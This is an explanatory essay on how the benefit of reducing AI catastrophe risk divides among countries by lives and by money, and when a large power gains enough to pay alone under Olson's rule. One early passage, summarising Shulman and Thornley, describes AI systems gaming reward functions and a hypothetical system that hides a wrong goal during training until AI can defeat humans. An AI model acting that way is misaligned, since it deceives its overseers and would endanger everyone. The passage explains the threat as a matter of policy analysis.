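# National shares of the benefit from reducing AI catastrophe risk, and whether large powers gain enough to act alone

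## Why one country's spending on AI risk benefits every country

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced AI kills a large part of humanity, across all countries. Governments can make one less likely by spending money, for instance on research into controlling AI systems, and the lower risk protects everyone on Earth, whoever paid. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so if the United States pays to reduce the risk, about 24 of every 25 people it protects live in other countries. Whether the United States still gains by paying depends on how large the reduction is, what it costs, and how much the government thinks a lower risk of death is worth to its own people.

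Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe one way an AI catastrophe could happen. Developers train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that it scores higher. Writing a rule that captures what people actually want has proved very hard. One system learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another seemed to have learned to collect the coin at the end of each level of a video game, which was always at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, they found that the system's real goal was to keep heading right. A much more capable system with a wrong goal would have reason to perform well in training and conceal that goal until AI systems together had enough power to defeat any human response.

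In such a catastrophe, people in other countries would be as likely to die as people in the country that built the AI system. Shulman and Thornley add that countries and companies in a race may neglect safety, and that whoever most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy a dangerous system. A country that is careful with its own AI therefore remains at risk from systems built elsewhere.

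The likelihood of an AI catastrophe is a matter of judgment. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential within a century at 10 percent. In a 2022 survey, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment at 5 percent. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of those they use. But working out who gains from a given cut in risk requires only the size of the cut, not the level of the risk. Going from 10 percent to 9.9 percent saves as many lives on average as going from 2 percent to 1.9 percent, because both are cuts of 0.1 percentage points (pp).

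### Public goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good when nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A lighthouse is the usual example, because a captain who paid nothing towards it can still see the light, and seeing it leaves no less for other ships. A global public good has the same two properties across borders.

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to the largest dangers. "Reductions in existential risks are global public goods", he wrote, and the market may therefore supply too little of them. His term is narrower than "AI catastrophe" in one respect, because it covers only threats to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to drastically and permanently curtail its potential. A disaster that killed five billion people and left the rest to rebuild would not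 count. The public-good reasoning still applies to AI catastrophe, since it requires only a danger that reaches every country.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) notes that some safety measures may also advance what AI systems can do, or may need advanced systems to work at all, so a government can want to share a safety technique and also want to keep it from a military rival. Even if the government keeps the technique secret and applies it only to AI systems at home, other countries still benefit, because those systems become less likely to kill people abroad.

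People also disagree about which textbook problem this resembles. In an online discussion titled *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, one participant rejects the comparison with an overgrazed pasture and prefers the lighthouse, because one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. Another answers that the scarce resource is risky behavior, because the more risk one party takes, the less the others can take before the total becomes unacceptable. The pasture comparison seems right for rules on who may build what, but the lighthouse is the better model for money spent on reducing the risk. The lighthouse doesn't fit a survival shelter for a chosen few, which a third participant brings up, because the shelter protects only the people inside and so is not a public good.

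Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. A country that contributes nothing to reducing AI risk gets the same protection as the country that paid. If every government therefore waits for others to pay, the world buys less safety than its people would jointly want.

One participant in the same discussion thinks preventing a catastrophe differs in an important way from protecting a shared pasture. A herder who holds back while the neighbors overgraze usually ends up worse off even if the pasture survives, whereas someone who pays more than their share to prevent a catastrophe, and succeeds, gets to stay alive. The reply is that one person's money is so unlikely to decide the outcome that their expected return is still negative. This is hard to dispute for individuals, and Shulman and Thornley accept something close to it. They argue that a safer world is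 in many people's interest, but that working for one is in few people's, because whoever does the work bears a large part of the burden and receives a small part of the benefit.

Unlike an individual, a state can count the benefit to all its people and tax them all to pay for it. The economist Mancur Olson asked when one member of a group gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it, and a large country is an obvious candidate. Shulman and Thornley also note that because people abroad would benefit too, the United States has an argument for asking other governments to share the cost.

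### What a small cut in risk is worth

Take a country of 100 million people and a catastrophe that would kill all of them. Suppose some program lowers the chance of that catastrophe by 0.1 pp, which is 1 in 1,000. The expected benefit is the cut in probability times the number of deaths:

0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000 expected lives saved.

The figure of 100,000 lives is an average. The program either prevents the catastrophe and saves 100 million people, or it changes nothing. Shulman and Thornley suggest picturing a huge set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and differ in what we are uncertain about. The program prevents the catastrophe in 1 of every 1,000 of these worlds, which averages to 100,000 lives saved per world. The average depends on the assumed death toll. If the catastrophe killed five of every nine people, roughly the minimum that Shulman and Thornley assume,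 the same program would save about 56,000 expected lives.

To compare lives with dollars, governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total a population would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. It is not the price of a particular person's life or the amount someone would pay to escape certain death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. On average, this would prevent one death among them, so their VSL is the $14.2 million they would pay in total.

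The current official American value of a statistical life is $14.2 million, the Department of Transportation's figure for 2025. It was $9.1 million for 2012 and has increased because prices and real incomes have risen. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the method. To estimate such values, researchers either ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk or observe what they spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra pay they require to take a dangerous job. According to Shulman and Thornley, American agencies rely mainly on the wage evidence and European agencies on surveys. Poorer people can pay less for the same cut in risk, so a country's share of the worldwide benefit depends on whether one counts lives or money.

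If the people of the imaginary country had American incomes, the 100,000 expected lives would be worth $1.42 trillion to them. The benefit-cost ratio is that value divided by the program's cost. At a cost of $500 billion, the ratio is 2.8, and any ratio above 1 means the program is worth more than it costs.

Analysts usually also discount benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. Shulman and Thornley report that the White House office that reviews regulations instructs agencies to use annual discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. If the country pays the whole $500 billion today and the risk falls only after ten years, the $1.42 trillion benefit shrinks to about $1.06 trillion at 3 percent and $720 billion at 7 percent, and the ratio of benefit to cost falls to 2.1 or 1.4.

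These national ratios count only the benefit to one country's people, not to everyone else the program protects. At a cost of $2 trillion, the same program would have a national ratio of 0.7 even before discounting, so a government that considered only its own people would reject it. The global ratio, which counts the benefit to every country, could still be far above 1. When governments act separately, the world loses programs with a national ratio below 1 and a global ratio above 1.

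VSL studies typically price a cut of about 1 in 10,000 in the risk of dying within a year. A cut of 0.1 pp spread evenly over a decade is the same size each year, so the method is being applied to a risk reduction of the usual size. It is less suited to the kind of death involved, because the wage studies concern workers who die individually while their society carries on, and an AI catastrophe would kill their families and neighbors as well. Shulman and Thornley think the ordinary VSL is, if anything, too low for catastrophes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the British Treasury have both recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths in accidents, since cancer tends to be a worse way to die, and Shulman and Thornley extend this reasoning to nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. They don't extend it to AI specifically, and whether it applies would depend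 on how an AI catastrophe killed people.

### Whose lives a government counts

All of this assumes a government that counts the benefit to its own living citizens and nothing else. Foreigners get no weight, and neither do people not yet born. ("Citizens" is a little loose. Shulman and Thornley multiply by the whole American population of 330 million, which includes residents who are not citizens.)

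This is hard to defend as a moral view, and Shulman and Thornley say that saving foreigners' lives is morally important. They leave so much out for practical reasons. A government that treated the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would have to accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny cuts in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, or to pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies. Most voters would not accept this. Cost-benefit analysis based on what citizens would pay for their own safety would require much smaller sacrifices, and American agencies already have to use it for major regulations.

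Assuming that the government is selfish also sets a hard test for a program. If the program is worth its cost to Americans alone, counting the benefit to anyone else can only strengthen the case. The selfish government is the interesting one to study because a government that cares about the whole world has no motive to free ride.

The assumption that a government counts only benefits to its own people is close to current American procedure, though the rules have gone back and forth. The main document is Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions to agencies on how to analyze regulations. The 2003 version told agencies to focus on citizens and residents of the United States. A 2023 revision widened the scope, and *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the final text kept a global perspective for some cases. *Advice on Guidance*, by a peer reviewer of the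 draft, argues that the main analysis should cover only citizens and residents within the country's borders, and that any gain from counting foreigners to encourage international agreements depends on uncertain negotiation and compliance. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, a 2025 executive order, instructed the budget office to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. As recently as January 2025, the administration in office included foreign damage in its estimate of the harm from carbon emissions.

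Foreign aid offers a cruder measure of the weight a country puts on foreigners' welfare. In *Why World Redistribution Fails*, Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki calculated that American aid implies a weight on a foreigner as low as 1/2000 of the weight on an American. At that weight, the 24 foreigners protected alongside each American would add about 1 percent to the benefit, little enough to ignore. But the 1/2000 reflects both how much Americans care about foreigners and how much aid they expect to be wasted. A lower risk of catastrophe reaches foreigners without intermediaries, so the fear of waste has little bearing on it. If waste explains most of the low figure, the weight that matters for AI risk could be a good deal higher. A weight of only 1/24, about 4 percent, would double the benefit.

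A government can also count what its citizens would pay to act on their moral concerns. Shulman and Thornley would do so, and they cite the Justice Department, which once counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. In their own example, if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for refuges that would help later generations rebuild after a catastrophe, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

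On future generations, defenders of the assumption point out that governments spend far more on the present population than on storing nuclear waste or slowing climate change, and that they leave large debts to their successors. Critics reply that plans for nuclear waste run for hundreds of years, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The critics have a point about extinction, but the defenders' description still looks more accurate for a program that must be justified within a decade's budget.

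Governments can also neglect their own citizens, contrary to the assumption. Shulman and Thornley observe that politicians have little incentive to push for protection against a danger that few voters know about. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the lives saved by its rules on fine particles and ozone, saying its earlier valuations were too uncertain. Estimates of AI risk are much more uncertain. The United States therefore may not pay to reduce that risk, even if it would gain by doing so.

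The national benefit also leaves out anything that only the spender enjoys, such as commercial or military gains from more reliable AI.

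## Each country's share, counted in lives and in money

A country's national share, F, is the fraction of the worldwide benefit that goes to its own citizens. The simplest way to calculate it is to count lives. If an AI catastrophe would be equally likely to kill anyone on Earth, a program that reduces the risk protects everyone equally, so each country's share of the benefit equals its share of the world's population.

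According to the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the latest revision, the world had 8.2 billion people in 2024. The total is now about 8.3 billion. In the table below, the populations of India, China, the United States and Japan come from Worldometer's *most populous countries*, and the other three are round numbers. The last column applies the 0.1 pp cut in risk from the earlier example to a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

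| | Population in 2026 (millions) | F in lives | Expected lives saved by a 0.1 pp cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 17.8% | 1,477,000 |
| China | 1,413 | 17.0% | 1,413,000 |
| European Union | 450 | 5.4% | 450,000 |
| United States | 349 | 4.2% | 349,000 |
| Japan | 122 | 1.5% | 122,000 |
| United Kingdom | 70 | 0.8% | 70,000 |
| Tuvalu | 0.01 | 0.0001% | 10 |

Whichever country pays, more than four fifths of the people it protects live in other countries. The row for the European Union is a little misleading, because its 27 governments would have to agree before it could pay as one. Germany, its largest member, has 1.0 percent of the people protected.

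### Why China's share is shrinking

China had about 18 percent of the world's population around 2020 and has about 17 percent now. Between 2022 and 2026, its population fell by 0.9 percent while the world's grew by 3.5 percent, so about four fifths of the drop in its share over those years came from growth in other countries.

From now on, China's own population decline matters more. Chinese women now have fewer than 1.4 children on average, and the UN Population Division expects the country to lose 204 million people between 2024 and 2054, more than any other. In Worldometer's figures for 2050, China has 13.0 percent of the world's people, India 17.4 percent, the United States 3.9 percent and Japan 1.1 percent. On the UN's central projection, China would lose 786 million people by 2100, leaving it with about 6 percent of humanity.

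The figures for 2100 are much less certain than those for 2050. The UN's current projection of world population in 2100 is 700 million lower than the one it made a decade ago, partly because Chinese fertility fell further than expected. The central projection also assumes that fertility in countries like China will recover slightly, and China's share will fall faster if it doesn't.

The American population, by contrast, is still growing. It is projected to rise from 349 million in 2026 to 381 million in 2050, and the American share falls only because the world's population grows faster. A government that cares only about its own people should care about this rising number rather than the share. But the growth depends on immigration, which governments can change quickly. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Population Estimates and Projections Through 2100* (2026) reports that American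 population growth slowed in 2025 and that the bureau expects an eventual decline.

Which year's shares to use depends on when the program would lower the risk. For a program that works within ten years, the 2026 shares are close enough. For a danger that arrives in 2050, the 2050 shares fit better, but they include people not yet born. A government that counts only those alive today would leave them out, which would reduce the shares of countries with high birth rates.

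### If the risk is not the same for everyone

The table assumes that every person faces the same risk. It does not assume that everyone dies. If a catastrophe killed half the people in every country, Americans would still make up 4.2 percent of the dead. The shares change only if the death rate differs between countries:

F in lives = deaths in the country ÷ deaths worldwide.

The American share depends on how death rates differ between countries. Suppose a catastrophe killed five of every nine people, or 4.6 billion. If every American died, the American share would be 349 million out of 4.6 billion, or 7.6 percent. If only one American in four died, it would be 1.9 percent. China's share could be as high as 31 percent. A country's largest possible share is its population share divided by the fraction of humanity killed.

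The more people a catastrophe kills, the less a country's share of the deaths can differ from its share of world population. If 99 percent of humanity died, only 83 million people would survive. Americans would make up 3.2 percent of the dead if all the survivors were American, and 4.2 percent if none were. If everyone died, each country's share of the deaths would equal its share of the population.

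It is hard to say whether a catastrophe would kill a larger fraction of people in rich countries or in poor ones. Rich countries have more hospitals and larger stocks of food and medicine, so a catastrophe that worked by disease might be deadlier in poor countries. But rich countries also depend more on electricity grids and computer-run supply chains, and few of their people could feed themselves without them, so they might lose a larger fraction if infrastructure were destroyed. Without a reason to favor either possibility, equal risk is a sensible default, and the resulting estimate of the United States' share is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or so.

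### Counting years of life

Someone who dies at 20 loses more years than someone who dies at 70, so one can also count life-years, the years that people would otherwise have lived. This raises the share of countries whose people are young or live long.

A crude estimate of the years that a typical person has left is life expectancy minus median age. In round figures, that is 79 − 38 = 41 years for the United States, 78 − 40 = 38 for China, 72 − 29 = 43 for India, 85 − 50 = 35 for Japan and 73 − 31 = 42 for the world. Multiplying each population share by the country's years and dividing by the world's gives these shares of life-years:

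| | F in lives | F in life-years (rough) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| China | 17.0% | 15.4% |
| United States | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Japan | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The American share barely changes, because Americans are older than the average person but also live longer, and the two effects nearly cancel. China's share falls by about a tenth and Japan's by nearly a fifth.

The shortcut ignores that people who survive childhood usually live longer than the life expectancy at birth. This matters most where many children die, so the true figure for India is probably somewhat higher and the figures for the richer countries slightly lower. These corrections would make little difference to whether a country pays. The shortcut's error will grow for China, however, because its population is aging as well as shrinking.

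### Why the same cut in risk is worth more money in a rich country

Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, describe VSL as people's willingness to exchange their own income for safety, so it depends on how much they have. American output per person is about $88,000 a year, so the $1,420 that each person paid in the earlier example is 1.6 percent of an average American's income. In India, where output per person is about $2,800, the same payment would be half a year's income. An Indian who refuses to pay it needs the money for other things, such as food, and doesn't value life less than an American does.

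The income elasticity of VSL is the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1, VSL is proportional to income, so a country with a quarter of American income has a quarter of the American VSL. If the elasticity is 0.5, that country's VSL is half the American one, and if it is 1.5, the country's VSL is an eighth of the American one.

The elasticity makes it possible to estimate a VSL for a country that has no studies of its own. Most countries have none based on wages, because they lack detailed records of which jobs kill people. Viscusi and Masterman, in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, start from the American value and adjust it for income:

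VSL in a country = American VSL × (income there ÷ American income)^elasticity.

To estimate the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL), Viscusi and Masterman collected 953 VSL estimates from 68 wage studies and compared them with the workers' incomes. Researchers and journals tend to discard estimates that look too low, and these are often the imprecise ones, so the published average is too high. Viscusi and Masterman corrected for this by including each estimate's margin of error in the regression. They found an elasticity of about 0.5 among American studies and 1.1 among studies from other countries. Because 1.1 was statistically indistinguishable from 1, they recommend using 1 when adjusting one country's VSL to apply to another.

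With an American VSL of $9.6 million and 2015 incomes, their method gives an average VSL of $6.4 million in high-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries and $107,000 in low-income countries. Burundi has the lowest VSL, at $45,000. The results for poor countries are very sensitive to the elasticity, and an elasticity of 0.52 raises the average for low-income countries from $107,000 to $931,000.

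There is little evidence on poor countries. Only 190 of the 953 estimates came from outside the United States, and they covered 13 countries, all rich except India and Pakistan. The raw foreign estimates were also higher on average than the American ones ($15.6 million against $13.0 million), although the foreign workers earned less. Viscusi and Masterman attribute this to researchers abroad using American results to judge which answers were plausible. That may well be right, but it means the international elasticity depends on studies they consider badly biased.

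Surveys provide a partial check. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, repeated the estimate using studies that asked people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. The average elasticity was about 1, or 0.65 to 0.80 after controlling for other differences between the studies. It was about 0.55 in affluent countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. The wage and survey evidence both suggest that VSL rises more steeply with income in poorer countries.

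There is a limit to how steeply VSL can rise with income. A person's VSL should not be lower than the income they can still expect to earn, since they would lose at least that by dying. At an elasticity of 2, Viscusi and Masterman's average VSL for low-income countries would be $1,000, which is less than two years' income there, so 2 is clearly too high.

### The American share in money

A country's share in money is its population times its VSL, divided by the sum of that product over all countries. At an elasticity of 1, VSL is the same multiple of income per person in every country, so the multiple cancels and the money share equals the country's share of world income. At an elasticity of 0, VSL is the same in every country, so the money share equals the population share. Elasticities between 0 and 1 give a share between these two, at least for the United States.

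In round figures, the United States produced $31 trillion of the world's $117 trillion in 2025, China $19 trillion and India $4 trillion, at market exchange rates. These totals are enough to calculate each country's share if the elasticity is 1. An elasticity of 0.55 also requires the distribution of income in the rest of the world. The calculation below divides the other 5 billion people into about 1.05 billion who average $40,000 a year, 1.45 billion at $10,000, 1.8 billion at $2,900 and 0.75 billion at $900.

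| | F in lives | F in money, elasticity 0.55 | F in money, elasticity 1 (same as share of GDP) | Share of GDP after adjusting for local prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 14% | 26% | 15% |
| China | 17% | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| India | 18% | 9% | 4% | 8% |

The United States' share of the benefit is three to six times as large counted in money as in lives. India has the largest share of any country counted in lives, but 4 percent counted in money. China's share is nearly the same either way, because its output per person is close to the world average.

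With the current American VSL of $14.2 million, an elasticity of 1 implies a VSL of about $2.2 million in China and $450,000 in India. An elasticity of 0.55 implies $5.1 million and $2.1 million. The lower elasticity is hard to believe for India because it would make the Indian VSL about 750 times annual output per person, compared with 160 times in the United States. It also conflicts with the survey evidence that the elasticity is near 1 in poorer countries. The 4 percent figure is probably more accurate for India.

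Whether the United States or China has more at stake in money depends on the elasticity. China has four times as many people and the United States has 6.4 times the output per person, so the two shares are equal when 6.4 raised to the power of the elasticity is 4, which happens at an elasticity of about 0.75. Above that, the American share is larger. The adjusted range in the surveys, 0.65 to 0.80, includes values above and below this point. An elasticity of 1 seems the better choice for this comparison, because wage studies support it and it is common practice, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the claim that the American stake is larger.

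The last column of the table adjusts incomes for the fact that a dollar buys more in China and India than in the United States, as economists often do. With this adjustment and an elasticity of 1, the American share is 15 percent instead of 26. The adjustment makes sense for comparing how well people live, but market exchange rates seem more suitable for comparing what governments could spend on AI safety, since computer chips cost about the same everywhere and skilled researchers can move abroad.

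All of these figures assume that other governments would use a VSL transferred from the United States, but many use lower ones. Viscusi and Masterman found that Britain's transport department used $2.3 million in 2015, when the transferred value was $7.4 million, and that Australia used $2.7 million instead of $10.3 million. If all the other rich countries valued lives at a third of the transferred figure, the American share at an elasticity of 1 would rise from 26 to about 35 percent. The lower official values may come from different methods and don't show that Britons or Australians care less about their safety, but governments base their decisions on them.

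### A parallel from climate change

No one has published national shares of the benefit from preventing an AI catastrophe in this form, but economists have done something similar for carbon dioxide. The social cost of carbon is the total damage from emitting one more tonne, worldwide and over all later years. The national social cost of carbon is the part of that damage that falls on one country. Cutting carbon emissions, like reducing the risk of AI catastrophe, benefits every country regardless of who pays.

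Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, estimate how much of that cost falls on almost every country. They combine published estimates of the worldwide economic damage at different levels of warming, then divide the damage among countries according to population and income. Their main estimate is $6.74 per tonne of carbon for the world, of which $1.29 (19 percent) falls on the United States, $0.84 (12 percent) on China and $0.40 (6 percent) on India. The American share is again several times the country's share of world population.

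They also had to choose an income elasticity. They assume that richer countries are less vulnerable, so that when income doubles, damage as a fraction of income falls by about 22 percent. Damage in dollars per person then rises by about 56 percent. This is what an elasticity of 0.64 would give, which makes it possible to set their results roughly alongside the VSL calculation:

| Elasticity of dollar damage to income | United States | China | India |
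|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 11% | 17% | 12% |
| 0.64 (main estimate) | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 2% |
| 1.36 | 33% | 4% | 1% |

At an elasticity of 1, the American share is almost the same as the 26 percent above. China's is less than half as large, at least partly because the model starts from incomes in 2010, when China was much poorer relative to the United States.

The shares depend far less on the size of the danger than on the elasticity. Agarwala and Tol test values from 1.5 to 4.5°C for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Across that range, the worldwide cost of a tonne of emissions rises from about $2 to $12, but the American share stays at 19 percent. The same should hold for AI. People who disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of a catastrophe, or about how much a program would reduce it, can still agree on each country's share of the benefit.

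The method climate models use to divide a worldwide harm among populations of different size and wealth also applies to an AI catastrophe, but the harms differ. Most climate damage in such models is lost income, and it varies with geography because warm countries suffer more from further warming. An AI catastrophe would kill people, and a country's climate would not protect it.

The US government has also used a national figure in climate policy. During the first Trump administration, the EPA counted only damage to the United States. According to Agarwala and Tol, this and higher discount rates cut the official social cost of carbon from $43 to between $3 and $5 per tonne. During the second Trump administration, a memorandum told agencies to ignore the social cost of carbon unless a law explicitly requires it.

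### What each unit is for

An impartial count of whom a program protects should be in lives. An Indian and an American who survive because of the program have each gained a life, but an elasticity of 1 gives the American about 30 times the weight, so the count measures wealth as well as survival. American agencies avoid such weighting within the United States. The Department of Transportation, for instance, applies one VSL to all Americans, whatever they earn.

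Money is the right unit for what each country would pay. A poor country can have a large stake in lives and still be unable to spend much on protecting them, because its people need the money for other things. India has more lives at stake than any other country, but a plan that expected India to make the largest payment would fail. Agarwala and Tol use money for a similar reason. They ask how much compensation countries would owe each other for climate damage, and countries would pay it in money.

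Economists sometimes apply equity weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. If the weights are inversely proportional to income and the income elasticity of VSL is 1, they cancel the effect of income. The Indian VSL of $450,000 becomes $14.2 million, the same as the American one, and the money shares become population shares. Agarwala and Tol note that equity weights would likewise shift the social cost of carbon decidedly towards poorer countries. An impartial judge could use these weights, but a government deciding what to spend on its own people has no reason to.

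A selfish government will make the same decision whether it counts lives or money, since its own citizens gain the same either way, but mixing the two units produces large errors. Suppose a program cuts the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by 0.1 percentage points. It would save an expected 349,000 American lives, worth about $5 trillion at the American VSL. At an elasticity of 1, the benefit to the whole world is worth about $19 trillion, and the American share is 26 percent, or $5 trillion again. Someone who multiplied the $19 trillion by the American share of population, 4.2 percent, would get $0.8 trillion, about a sixth of the correct figure.

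## Olson's rule for when one member pays for everyone

A country that receives 4 percent of a benefit can still gain by paying the whole cost, if the benefit is large enough. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) concluded that self-interested people in a large group will normally contribute nothing because each can free ride, even if all of them would be better off if everyone contributed. Most social scientists of his time assumed that people with a common interest would work together to further it. His main exception is a group with a member whose own part of the benefit exceeds the total cost.

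In one of Olson's examples, property owners lobby for a tax rebate that goes to every owner in proportion to the value of their property, whether or not they helped. Suppose the property in a town is worth $100 million, and a campaign would win a rebate of 1 percent of its value. The owners together would gain $1 million, and someone with 5 percent of the property would gain $50,000. If the campaign costs $30,000, that owner does better to pay for all of it than to go without, and the other owners get their rebates for free. If it costs $80,000, the owner won't pay for it alone, even though the owners together would gain more than 12 times the cost.

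### The rule

Let V be the benefit to the whole group, F the fraction of it that goes to one member, and C the total cost. A member who pays for everything has a net gain of

F × V − C.

The member gains if F × V is greater than C. Dividing both sides by V gives Olson's rule:

F > C ÷ V.

Turning both fractions upside down gives a form that is easier to use:

V ÷ C > 1 ÷ F.

When the group is the whole world, V ÷ C is the global benefit-cost ratio. A country gains by paying alone if that ratio is higher than 1 ÷ F, which can be called the country's bar. In the town, the owner with 5 percent of the property has a bar of 20. The $30,000 campaign's ratio of 33 is above that bar, but the $80,000 campaign's ratio of 12.5 is below it.

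With the population shares worked out earlier, the bars are:

| | F in lives | Global ratio needed to pay alone |
|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% | 6 |
| China | 17.0% | 6 |
| European Union | 5.4% | 18 |
| United States | 4.2% | 24 |
| Japan | 1.5% | 68 |
| United Kingdom | 0.8% | 120 |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001% | 830,000 |

These thresholds are high for public spending. A program that returned $10 to the world for every dollar spent would be an excellent investment, but the United States would lose money by paying for it alone, because Americans would receive only 42 cents of the $10. If the program returned $48 for every dollar, Americans would receive $2.

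The rule is equivalent to requiring a national benefit-cost ratio above 1, because the national ratio is F times the global one. It is useful when a program's worth to the world has been estimated and a government wants to know whether its own people gain enough. The estimate must value every life at the payer's own VSL, or the population thresholds will be wrong. The choice of VSL matters most when comparing the United States with China.

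### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson classified groups by whether their members have a reason to act. A privileged group has at least one member who gains enough from the good to pay its whole cost. Such a group can get the good without agreement or organization, because one member will pay for it.

In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to pay for the good alone, but the group is small enough that members notice whether any one of them contributes. Suppose the members already share the cost of a good and one stops paying. The others' costs rise noticeably, so they may stop paying too. If the first member foresees this, it may keep paying. Olson thought an intermediate group might or might not get the good, but would never get it without at least some tacit coordination.

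A latent group is so large that no one notices or reacts when a particular member gives nothing. Latent groups get nothing unless someone forces members to contribute or offers them a reward that only contributors receive. Olson called these penalties and rewards selective incentives. Many labor unions, for example, have made membership a condition of employment. Olson also pointed out that no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions, despite the strength of patriotism, and that all rely on taxes.

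The world's 8.3 billion people are a latent group, and so are the 349 million people in the United States. But the American government can tax its people, which in effect makes them one member with 4.2 percent of the benefit. No government can tax the others, but there are only about 200 governments, and the rest would notice if the United States or China stopped contributing.

Whether the world's states are a privileged or an intermediate group depends on how the program's cost compares with its benefits. If a program is worth $10 trillion to the world, and we assume for now that every government values a life at the same amount, the American share of the benefit is $420 billion and the Chinese share is $1.7 trillion. If the program costs $300 billion, either country would gain by paying for all of it, so the group is privileged. If it costs $3 trillion, no state gains enough to pay alone,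 so the group is intermediate, even though the benefit to the world would still be more than three times the cost.

Inequality between countries makes the group more likely to be privileged. If 200 countries had equal populations, each would get 0.5 percent of the benefit and have a bar of 200. The real world has about as many countries, but the two largest have bars of 6. Olson observed more generally that, of two groups with the same number of members, the one whose members have very unequal stakes is more likely to provide itself with the good.

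Olson wrote only that there is a "presumption" that a privileged group will get the good. If several members would each gain by paying, they may all hold back because each wrongly believes that another will pay. He thought they were unlikely to keep making this mistake permanently. That is not very reassuring for an AI catastrophe, which could happen before they corrected it.

### How much one member buys

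Even a member who gains by paying will usually buy too little of the good. Olson argued that whether a member buys any depends on total benefits and costs, while how much it buys depends on what the next dollar adds.

He illustrated the second with a farm tenant who buys all the fertilizer and gives half the crop to the landlord. The tenant will stop buying fertilizer when another dollar's worth adds less than $2 to the crop, because the tenant keeps only half of what it adds. Together, the tenant and landlord would gain from using more, until another dollar's worth adds only $1. If the landlord paid half the fertilizer bill, the tenant would choose the right amount. Olson showed that, in general, voluntary contributions reach the best level for the group only if each member pays the same fraction of any additional cost as it receives of the additional benefit.

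A country that pays for everything gets only a small part of the benefit, so it would stop spending too soon. The United States would stop when another dollar added less than $24 to the world's benefit, and China when another dollar added less than $6. The world should continue until another dollar adds only $1.

How much money this leaves unspent depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, argues that in a research field with many separate problems, each doubling of total spending adds roughly the same benefit. He assumes that some problems are thousands of times harder than others, and that hard problems are worth no more on average than easy ones. If ten problems cost $1 million each to solve and another ten cost $10 million each, solving the first ten takes $10 million and the second ten $100 million, for about the same benefit.

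The pattern is roughly the same whether researchers start with the easiest problems, start with those that offer the best value for money, or work on everything at once. When Cotton-Barratt simulated a field in which researchers worked on all 100 problems in parallel, the value of additional effort fell to about a quarter of its earlier level as total effort grew from 200 units to 1,000, compared with a fifth on a logarithmic curve. The logarithmic approximation is less accurate early and late in a field's development, and it fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. That could be true of AI safety, so the following example is only an illustration.

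Suppose that spending C produces a global benefit of

V = $1,000 billion × ln(1 + C ÷ $10 billion),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first dollar adds $100 to the world's benefit. After $10 billion of spending, another dollar adds $50, and after $90 billion it adds $10. In general, with C in billions, another dollar adds 1,000 ÷ (10 + C) dollars.

The world's best level of spending is where this equals 1, so 10 + C = 1,000 and C is $990 billion. A state with a fraction F of the benefit stops where F × 1,000 ÷ (10 + C) equals 1, which gives

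C = 1,000 × F − 10.

The table applies Olson's rule to a state with 4.2 percent of the benefit, like the United States, and one with 17.2 percent, close to China's share. Both states still value a life at the same amount. The last column gives the world's net benefit (benefit minus cost) as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| | Spending | Global benefit | Net benefit compared with the best possible |
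|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the world | $990 billion | $4,605 billion | 100% |
| State with 17.2% | $162 billion | $2,845 billion | 74% |
| State with 4.2% | $32 billion | $1,435 billion | 39% |
| State with 1% or less | $0 | $0 | 0% |

The state with 4.2 percent of the benefit spends only about 3 percent of what the world should spend. Because the first dollars do the most good, this still produces 39 percent of the possible net benefit. The world loses the other $2.2 trillion. If returns diminished more slowly, the world would lose more when the state stopped early.

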